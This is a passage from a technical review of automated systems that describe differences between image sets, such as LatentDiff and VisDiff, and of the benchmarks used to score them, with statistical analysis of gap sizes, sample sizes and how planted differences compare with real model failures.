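KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Measured in bits, JSD ranges from 0 when P and Q are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it, so LatentDiff assigns the feature to a set using the sign of the difference in average activation.

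JSD suits rare differences better than the gap does. If a binary feature is on for 10% of A and none of B, the gap is 0.1 and the JSD is about 0.052 bits. If it is on for 55% of A and 45% of B, the gap is still 0.1 but the JSD is only 0.007 bits. A common feature would have to be on for about 63% of A and 37% of B to match the rare one's JSD.

LatentDiff describes each feature with the five words closest to its direction in CLIP's space, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. It then returns the top five features for each side.

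The second method, which is meant for concepts that the autoencoder lacks, first finds the images that are most typical of one set and describes them afterwards. It trains a small classifier to tell A's vectors from B's. The classifier's log-odds for a vector h estimate the log of the density ratio

r(h) = p_A(h) / p_B(h),

which is how much more common images like h are in A than in B. (Unequal set sizes only add a constant, which doesn't affect the order.) A plain photograph of a dog is about equally likely in both sets, so its ratio is near 1. A dog on a surfboard appears only in A, so its ratio is very high, however few such photographs there are. An appendix to the paper gets the direction backwards and links low ratios with A.

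LatentDiff takes the ten most extreme images from each side, captions them with BLIP-2, and prompts GPT-5-mini to describe how the two groups of captions differ. VisDiff's proposer works in much the same way but uses a random sample of images. Training LatentDiff's classifier usually takes less than 15 seconds. Using three to five images per side works almost as well as using ten.

### The scores

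Flora and colleagues score answers on Noisy-Diff with vectors rather than a judge. They use a separate language model to convert the system's answer and the reference description into vectors, then compute the cosine similarity between the two. For the autoencoder method, the score is the highest similarity among its five features.

An answer that is only related to the planted difference gets substantial credit under cosine similarity, but not from a judge looking for the same meaning. In one pair, the planted difference was horses and LatentDiff answered "pasture", which scored 0.58. Flora and colleagues argue that scores like this are conservative, since horses often stand in pastures and the two sets probably differed in pastures too. But someone who read only "pasture" would not learn that horses were missing from one set.

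Running VisDiff on all 1,826 pairs would have taken too long, so the researchers compared the systems on 15 pairs per parent, or 90 in all:

| System | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 |
| GSCLIP, choosing from 20,000 words | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, density ratio only (main text) | 0.468 |
| LatentDiff, density ratio only, five descriptions (appendix) | 0.615 |
| LatentDiff, autoencoder only, five features | 0.548 |
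| LatentDiff, three features and two descriptions | 0.678 |

The autoencoder method beat VisDiff for all six parents, by margins ranging from 0.17 for motorcycles to 0.45 for cats. It averaged 0.563 on the full set of pairs. It took 0.96 hours, while VisDiff took 5.4 hours on the same hardware.

VisDiff also did worse when the added object was rarer. The correlation between its score and the object's scarcity averaged −0.23, compared with about zero for the autoencoder method. However, VisDiff's average is only about two standard errors from zero if the 90 pairs count as independent, and the correlation for TVs was strongly positive.

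The density ratio's two scores are hard to reconcile. Most likely, 0.468 counts one description and 0.615 counts the best of five. If so, the density ratio is the better of the two methods when both are scored the same way, although Flora and colleagues describe it as the weaker one. They also don't say how many of VisDiff's descriptions counted. If only one did, and four more would have raised its score as much as they raised the density ratio's, VisDiff would score about 0.45. That would still be the lowest best-of-five score, but by a much smaller margin.

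The most informative comparison in the table is between VisDiff and the density ratio, because both give a language model short captions of a few images and differ mainly in which images they use. Even the lower of the two density-ratio scores is 0.17 above VisDiff's. Flora and colleagues attribute VisDiff's failures to random sampling, which can miss rare concepts. But in these sets, VisDiff's sample should usually include at least one example of the concept, so the density ratio probably helps more by filling the prompt with relevant images, so that the difference no longer looks accidental.

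On ImageNet, the autoencoder method averaged 0.41. Computing the vectors took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The score stayed about the same as the researchers increased the number of images from 200,000 to a million, which shows that size alone doesn't hurt the method. It doesn't show how well the method finds rarer differences, because a larger sample of the same data also contains more examples of the missing category.

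Flora and colleagues present three ImageNet examples as successes: "builder" for buildings, "apartment" for establishments and "armor" for protective coverings. A strict judge could reject all three. There is no VisDiff score for comparison and no score for random words, so it is hard to tell how much better 0.41 is than guessing.

### A benchmark and a winner from the same researchers

Flora and colleagues designed both Noisy-Diff and LatentDiff, the system that does best on the benchmark, and several of their choices suit LatentDiff. Every planted difference is an object with a short name, and the autoencoder method answers in single words, while VisDiff answers in phrases. If the planted difference were "surfboard", "a dog riding a wave on a surfboard" would be a good answer, but the extra words would probably make it less similar to "surfboard" than the single word is.

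GSCLIP also picks single words from the list, and it scored well above VisDiff, which also suggests that this format helps. But GSCLIP compares the words with every image, so its advantage may come from not sampling. The format can't explain everything, because the density-ratio method has a language model write its answers and still beat VisDiff.

The researchers also report a stricter measure, which counts an answer as correct only if it contains the reference word or a synonym. LatentDiff's first answer was correct 11% of the time, and at least one of its first five was correct 24% of the time, compared with 3% and 13% for GSCLIP. LatentDiff therefore still leads GSCLIP when cosine similarity isn't used, but by this measure none of its first five answers named the planted object in about three quarters of cases. The researchers don't report this measure for VisDiff.

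On VisDiffBench, which other people built, LatentDiff's advantage mostly disappears. Flora and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with a version of VisDiff that uses GPT-5-mini, again by cosine similarity:

| Tier | VisDiff | LatentDiff (autoencoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Hard | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The score gaps on the medium and hard tiers could easily be due to chance with 50 pairs. This fits the explanation that LatentDiff's strength is finding rare differences, since almost every image in these sets should show the difference. The easy tier also shows that even good answers can score well below 1 on this measure. VisDiff's original version almost always had a correct answer among its top five there, yet the newer version averages only 0.70.

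The dilution experiments independently support the general claim that systems like VisDiff fail when differences are rare. Truetsch and colleagues did not test LatentDiff, however, so the claim that it solves the problem has no such support. Flora and colleagues did not compare LatentDiff with CCDiff, the system by Bisht and colleagues, and the VisDiff they ran on VisDiffBench still used captions from BLIP-2. A current vision-language model would be much better at noticing a banana in the corner of a photograph, but it would still have to pick out the banana as the difference that matters. On sets like the ImageNet halves, a small random sample would usually not contain a banana at all.

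## How planted differences compare with real model failures

A real failure can be hard to find even when it involves something common. Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on ImageNet photographs. Set A contained those that the classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both got wrong, and set B contained those they got right. The top two descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". To check whether people made photographs harder to classify, the researchers used an object detector to find photographs containing a person. They then compared accuracy on photographs with and without people, using only classes in which roughly half the photographs contained a person. The last column of the table gives the gap for "contains a person", assuming that exactly half did.

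| Model | Accuracy with a person | Accuracy without | Difference | Gap between errors and successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 points | 0.032 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 points | 0.043 |
| Ensemble | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 points | 0.034 |

Given 10,000 photographs with people and 10,000 without, ResNet-50 would get 3,276 of the first group wrong and 3,004 of the second. People would therefore appear in 52.2% of its errors (3,276 of 6,280) and 49.0% of its successes (6,724 of 13,720). The gap between these shares is 0.032, while a cleanly planted difference has a gap close to 1.

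In general, if a share p of all inputs has some property, the model's error rate is e₁ with the property and e₀ without it, and its overall error rate is e, then

gap = p(1 − p)(e₁ − e₀) / (e(1 − e)).

The gap would be 1 only if the model failed on every input with the property and on none without it, and few real models behave like that. Even the gap of 0.4 in VisDiffBench's sets at 40% purity corresponds to a very large failure. If a model had ResNet-50's overall error rate and half the photographs contained people, a gap of 0.4 would require its accuracy to be about 51% on photographs with people and 86% on those without.

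A serious failure can also have a small gap if it affects few inputs. Suppose a model gets 60% of night-time photographs wrong and 30% of the rest, but only 5% of photographs are taken at night. Night-time photographs then make up about 10% of the model's errors and 3% of its correct answers, a gap of 0.07.

### What a small gap costs

When a description is true of every item in A and none in B, four items from each set are enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. For smaller gaps, the standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number needed from each set:

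n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of sets A and B for which the description is true. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For a 70/30 split, n = 7.84 × 0.42/0.16, or about 20. For people in ResNet-50's errors, n = 7.84 × 0.499/0.0316², or about 3,900.

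| True of A | True of B | Gap | Items needed from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 20 |
| 58% | 42% | 0.16 | 150 |
| 54% | 46% | 0.08 | 610 |
| 52.2% | 49.0% | 0.032 | 3,900 |

The two middle rows use gaps of the size that crowdworkers measured for OpenD5's main examples. VisDiffBench's web-search sets have only 100 images each, which is too few to reliably confirm a gap of 0.032, however good the system.

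The figure of 3,900 is also optimistic, because it applies only when someone has already named the description and can check it without mistakes. If a detector finds 90% of the people and wrongly reports a person in 10% of the other photographs, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth and the number rises to about 6,100. If the auditor instead has 30 candidate descriptions and adjusts the test for all of them, the number roughly doubles from 3,900 to 8,000.

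Confirming a gap of this size takes about 2,000 errors, even with unlimited successes to compare against. A model that is right 95% of the time would make that many errors on a test set of about 40,000 images, and a more accurate model would require an even larger set, which makes its mistakes harder to study this way.

The proposer's task is even harder, because it has to notice the difference in a small sample. VisDiff draws 20 images from each set. If 70% of set A and 30% of set B have a property, the sample from A shows it more often in over 99% of draws. But when people appear in 52.2% of errors and 49.0% of successes, the error sample has more images with people in only about 52% of draws. In about 36%, the success sample has more, so a proposer that simply counted would get the direction wrong.

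VisDiff may have identified people as a difference because the gap was larger in the sets it actually compared than in the check, which used only some of their classes. Elsewhere in the paper, Dunlap and colleagues put ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at 75%. If that figure is for the same version of the model, the classes in which people often appear are harder than average even when nobody is in the picture. In the full comparison, the difference described as "people" would then partly reflect the kinds of object that people are photographed with. The phrase "people interacting with objects" is also narrower than "contains a person", and its gap could be larger. Or GPT-4 may have guessed well, as clutter and people are fairly obvious reasons for a classifier to fail.

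The accuracy check is still good evidence that VisDiff's description was at least partly right, since all three rows of the table support it. But all three rows use the same photographs, and the researchers don't give a margin of error or say how many photographs they used.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ResNet-50 and a CLIP classifier on each class. For tobacco shops, CLIP was right 96% of the time and ResNet-50 50% of the time, and VisDiff reported that CLIP did better on images with a "sign hanging from the side of a building". This makes sense, since CLIP can read signs. But every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 photographs per class. If so, CLIP correctly classified only 23 to 25 tobacco shop photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. With sets that small, a description needs a gap of nearly 0.4 between them to have a good chance of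 passing a test.

### Several causes at once

A model usually has more than one weakness. If three unrelated problems each cause a third of the errors, a description of any one problem can be true of at most about a third of set A. The description's gap is then at most about 0.33, even if the problem never occurs among the successes.

D3 and VisDiffBench have one reference difference per pair, and a system gets full marks for naming it once. SynD5 has two planted differences, but only one earns credit, and Noisy-Diff has one in each direction. OpenD5's error-analysis problems probably have several causes, but without reference answers nobody can count the causes a system misses.

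The best evidence on multiple causes comes from slice discovery, a related field in which algorithms sort a model's errors into groups that a person then describes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues built a test for these algorithms, called SpotCheck, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. To plant a failure, they mislabelled all training pictures of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle, so the classifier learned to get them wrong. Each classifier had one to three such blindspots.

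All four algorithms found a smaller share of the blindspots when there were more of them. A common mistake was to merge two blindspots into one group. A set-difference system could easily make a similar mistake by returning one vague description that covers both problems, and a lenient judge might give it half a mark for each.

### A difference that is obvious but irrelevant

A model's errors and successes nearly always differ in ways that don't help a developer, most obviously in their mix of classes. If a classifier often confuses breeds of dog, dogs will make up a larger share of its errors than of its successes, and "dogs" will correctly describe a sizeable difference between the two sets. But the developer probably knew that already from the accuracy for each class, and wants to know which photographs of dogs cause trouble.

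SynD5 uses distractors to test directly whether a system can pick out the relevant difference from competing ones, though only in sets of ten texts. VisDiffBench is meant to have just one difference per pair, and the D3 tasks give the system no goal that would make one true difference more relevant than another. Noisy-Diff's dogs appear in many settings, but both sets share them, so the settings add clutter without adding a competing difference.

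Restricting the comparison to one class, as Dunlap and colleagues did for tobacco shops, removes differences in class mix but leaves a much smaller set of errors.

### Causes with no short name

Many planted answers are a word or a brief phrase, such as "surfboard" or "origami". Failures in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them, often depend on how things are arranged. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a dumpster that looks like a truck. A list of tags such as "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" doesn't record that the person is hiding the bicycle.

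Of the benchmarks here, GESD comes closest to a test with real failures and known answers. Its mistakes come from four object detectors and a segmentation model (which outlines objects pixel by pixel), run on about 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the mistakes and defined 42 kinds of failure, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual mistakes to these definitions.

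The last step made the test easier than real auditing. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer for every mistake that fitted none of the definitions. The remaining mistakes are real model failures and the answer key is clean, but a real auditor would also have to sort through the unexplained errors.

GESD also shows why describing whole images can hide a failure. A street scene may contain ten faces, of which the detector misses only the one behind a lamp post. When the researchers looked for "faces partially hidden by objects" one face at a time, eight of the ten best-matching examples were correct, compared with six when they counted errors per image. VisDiffBench and Noisy-Diff compare whole images, so neither tests whether a system can find such failures face by face. VisDiffBench also has no differences in position or size.

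A failure without a short name is also difficult to grade. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked three people with some training in machine learning to describe each group of images from slice discovery algorithms. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three differed for 30%. Some groups probably mixed several problems, so the disagreement isn't all about wording. Still, a benchmark that used one person's description as the reference would mark many reasonable answers wrong.

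### Properties the models cannot see

A system that works from captions can't report what the captions leave out. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) measured how much captions can leave out. They tested how accurately a model could tell which of three very large image collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

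| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Only coarse structure (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Long captions, with a text model trained on them | 66.1% |
| Short captions, with a text model trained on them | 63.8% |
| Captions, with GPT-4o shown 120 examples per collection | 52.9% |
| A list of which ImageNet objects are present | 52.0% |
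| Only the average colour of each image | 48.5% |

An image classifier was right 82.0% of the time, so there was plainly a lot to find. GPT-4o was right 52.9% of the time, about the same as a simple model given only which objects were present. A text model trained on a very large number of captions did better, which suggests that GPT-4o lost accuracy partly from captioning and partly from having so few examples. Average colour alone gave 48.5%, mostly because YFCC's images are darker, which a caption would rarely mention.

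GPT-4o also summarized the three collections. It described YFCC as full of people, outdoor scenes and social events, and DataComp as full of single objects on plain backgrounds. These descriptions are useful, and separate analyses of objects and common words gave a similar picture. But the summaries don't mention that fine texture alone is almost enough to identify an image's source. A description of a classifier's errors could miss the cause in the same way if they depend on compression or sensor noise. Even if the right description exists, a proposer that reads captions would be unlikely to write it.

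VisDiffBench tests a mild version of this problem in hard pairs such as buttercream and fondant icing, but it includes no pairs that differ in image quality. The text benchmarks avoid the problem because the language model reads the texts directly.

Specialist images are harder for general models to read. Shen and colleagues built RadDiffBench for chest X-rays. GPT-4o proposed 150 differences, and radiologists kept 57 that would be useful in practice. Each pair of sets averages about 600 X-rays. No reliable classifier existed for sorting the X-rays, so the researchers sorted them by their written reports. This is sensible, but it limits the benchmark to findings that radiologists write down. A diagnostic model might fail on images from a particular machine, and the reports may not mention the machine.

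### When there may be no difference to find

Some model errors have no common cause and may come from wrong labels or borderline images. An auditor needs a system that reports no difference in such cases. The standard versions of D3, SynD5 and VisDiffBench don't test this, because every pair of sets has a difference to find. OpenD5 may include pairs without one, but nobody knows which.

VisDiff's run at 0% purity comes closest to testing whether a system invents differences when none exist. Both sets had the same make-up, and VisDiff's accuracy was close to zero. This shows that it didn't name the planted difference, but it may have invented another, which would also have scored zero. VisDiff keeps candidate differences that pass a significance test at the 5% level, so with 30 candidates and no real difference, one or two would probably pass by chance.

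*DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark of web page screenshots, measures false reports by including 500 pairs with no difference. It compares single images, but the same idea would be easy to apply to sets. An auditor can do the same check without a benchmark by splitting the successes at random into two halves and running the system on them. Whatever it reports is a false alarm, and the scores of these false alarms indicate how high a real finding should score to be believed.

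### Explanations without an answer key

ImageNetV2's creators tried to repeat the process that produced ImageNet, yet models trained on ImageNet were 11 to 14% less accurate on the new images. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two datasets with VisDiff, its top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". That description is plausible, but it has not been established as the cause of the drop in accuracy.

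They conjecture that the images' age explains both the description and some of the lost accuracy. ImageNetV2's upload dates all fall between 2012 and 2014, while ImageNet was complete by 2010 (or before 2012, according to another part of the paper). Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users between 2012 and 2014.

The time difference is well supported. In the class "horizontal bar", VisDiff reported men's gymnastics, and the researchers found photographs of the 2012 Olympics, which took place after ImageNet was collected. The rest of the argument is weaker. The upload dates are for Flickr, a different photo-sharing site, so the description is probably about a style of photograph and not its source. The researchers also did not test whether models do worse on photographs in that style. They could have compared accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with and without the style, as they did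 for ImageNet images with and without people.

The class-level findings need similar caution. Dunlap and colleagues ran 1,000 comparisons, one per class, and present some of the highest-scoring ones. The top scores out of 1,000 will look impressive even if many of the differences are accidental.

VisDiff compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and reported that the newer one made more images with frames or borders. To check this, the researchers searched for long, straight white lines with an edge detector, and found them in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older one's. The gap is only about 8 percentage points, but the check didn't depend on VisDiff or CLIP, and the images came from prompts that VisDiff had not used to find the difference.

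Real differences can also be large. Many maths answers in the Tulu 3 training data ended with "I hope it is correct". *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) reports that numbered instructions were 95.7 percentage points more common in the prompts for those answers than in other prompts. All of these examples came from one subset, whose makers had told the model that generated it to add the phrase, so the difference had been planted, though not for a benchmark. Gaps this large are plausible when a pattern has a single source, but much less so when a model's errors have many causes.

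The same thesis describes another way to score descriptions without an answer key, by testing whether they predict anything. A system called VibeCheck compared image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash and proposed ten stylistic differences, such as whether a caption tells a story. Scores on those ten differences were enough to identify a caption's model 99% of the time. This shows that the descriptions together capture a real difference, but not that each one is right. Dunlap also warns that repeated runs can produce different descriptions.

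### Whether benchmark rankings carry over

The low scores on real data would matter less to an auditor choosing between systems if the system that did best on planted differences also did best on real failures. The most direct evidence again comes from slice discovery. Plumb and colleagues tested four algorithms on their pictures of shapes, then on photographs from COCO, again using wrong labels to plant the failures. Johnson and colleagues, an overlapping group, tested two of the four on failures that nobody had planted.

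| Algorithm | Planted failures, shapes: share found | Planted failures, photographs: share found | Natural failures: people's descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 73% |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | not tested |
| Random sample of errors | not tested | not tested | 35% |

Moving from coloured shapes to photographs roughly halved PlaneSpot's score and cut Spotlight's by more than four fifths, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient standard for the photographs. Domino overtook Spotlight, but the ranking otherwise stayed the same. With only four algorithms, a ranking at least this similar would occur by chance one time in six. The researchers attribute part of the change to Domino's use of CLIP, which was probably better suited to photographs than to shapes.

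Domino did better than PlaneSpot on natural failures but worse on planted ones. In the study of natural failures, 15 people looked at groups of images and described where they thought the model was failing. Johnson and colleagues then collected new images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. Only the difference between Domino and the random sample was statistically significant, so the reversal could be due to chance. This study also scored people's descriptions, while the study of planted failures scored the groups of images themselves.

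People who looked at 20 random errors found a substantial weakness 35% of the time, so some natural failures are much easier to find than the effect of people on ResNet-50. But a weakness can meet this 20-point standard and still have a small gap. If a model is right 70% of the time overall and 50% of the time on a group that makes up a tenth of the images, the group accounts for 16.7% of errors and 7.1% of successes, a gap of just under 0.10.

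Johnson and colleagues also found that a description could fit a group of errors well and still be wrong about the model. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Plumb and colleagues explain how this happens. If a model gets 90% of photographs of zebras with people right, an algorithm could group the other 10% together and give the impression that the model always fails on such photographs. Set-difference systems guard against this mistake by comparing errors with successes, because zebras with people would also appear among the successes.

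Zhang and colleagues more recently ran their system, GH-ESD, on GESD and on older tests with known biases, including Waterbirds, whose makers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds. The score is the share of the ten best-matching examples that belong to the failure in question. GH-ESD and an older algorithm, FACTS, both scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, which was too easy to separate them. On GESD's detection failures, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and FACTS 0.28. On NICO++, a harder test with planted correlations, GH-ESD led by only 0.06 to 0.08.

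Some of FACTS's drop comes from using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. It classifies whole images, so Zhang and colleagues had to mark an image as an error if the detector got anything in it wrong. HiBug2, which describes individual objects with tags, was a fairer comparison on GESD and scored 0.63.

GESD also has a weakness as a test of whether a system can find unexpected failures. GH-ESD gets some of its candidate descriptions by giving a language model a short account of the task and asking what is likely to go wrong, without showing it any images. These candidates alone scored 0.62, those drawn from image captions scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. Most of the system's success therefore came from general knowledge about what detectors find difficult, which the experts who defined the failures also had. That knowledge is useful to a developer, but it won't help with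 a failure nobody would expect. SynD5 can better measure the ability to find unexpected differences, because a program picks its differences at random.

A correct description of a failure can help developers improve a model. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that fit the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person." The detector's score for finding bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. Developers can measure this kind of improvement without a reference description, and it is closer to what they want than a match with somebody's wording.

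### What controlled tests are good for

Planted differences are still useful for testing systems. When a system fails on real errors, the cause could be the proposer, the ranker or the captions, or there may be nothing to find. With a planted difference, researchers can change one part at a time. Zhong and colleagues did this to separate the effects of the goal and the ranker, and Dunlap and colleagues did it to compare rankers. Plumb and colleagues also point out that false discoveries can only be counted when every true failure is known.

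SynD5 is also cheaper to rerun than OpenD5 because it does not require paid human graders. The lower cost makes repeated runs practical, and without them, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better.

The broad lessons from planted tests may carry over better than the scores. In tests on images of shapes, Plumb and colleagues found that several blindspots are harder to find than one, and that narrowly defined blindspots are harder to find than broad ones. Both results held for photographs. The researchers advise against using the scores from the shape tests to estimate performance on realistic images.

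Planted tests are a reasonable way to rule systems out, because a system that can't tell dogs from cats in two clean sets is unlikely to find a gap of 0.03 in a mixed one. But a low score is a good reason to reject a system only if the test images resemble the ones it will be used on and the reference descriptions are sound. Domino looked mediocre on shapes partly because CLIP suits photographs better, and a system can lose marks on VisDiffBench because a reference description is true of both sets.

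Planted differences can also be hard to find. Flora and colleagues already make theirs sparse by selecting photographs by their object labels. Someone could use the same labels to build two sets of 4,000 photographs, with people in 52% of one and 49% of the other, then add a second cause and an irrelevant difference in the mix of objects. The answer would still be known, and the gap would be about as large as the one behind ResNet-50's errors.
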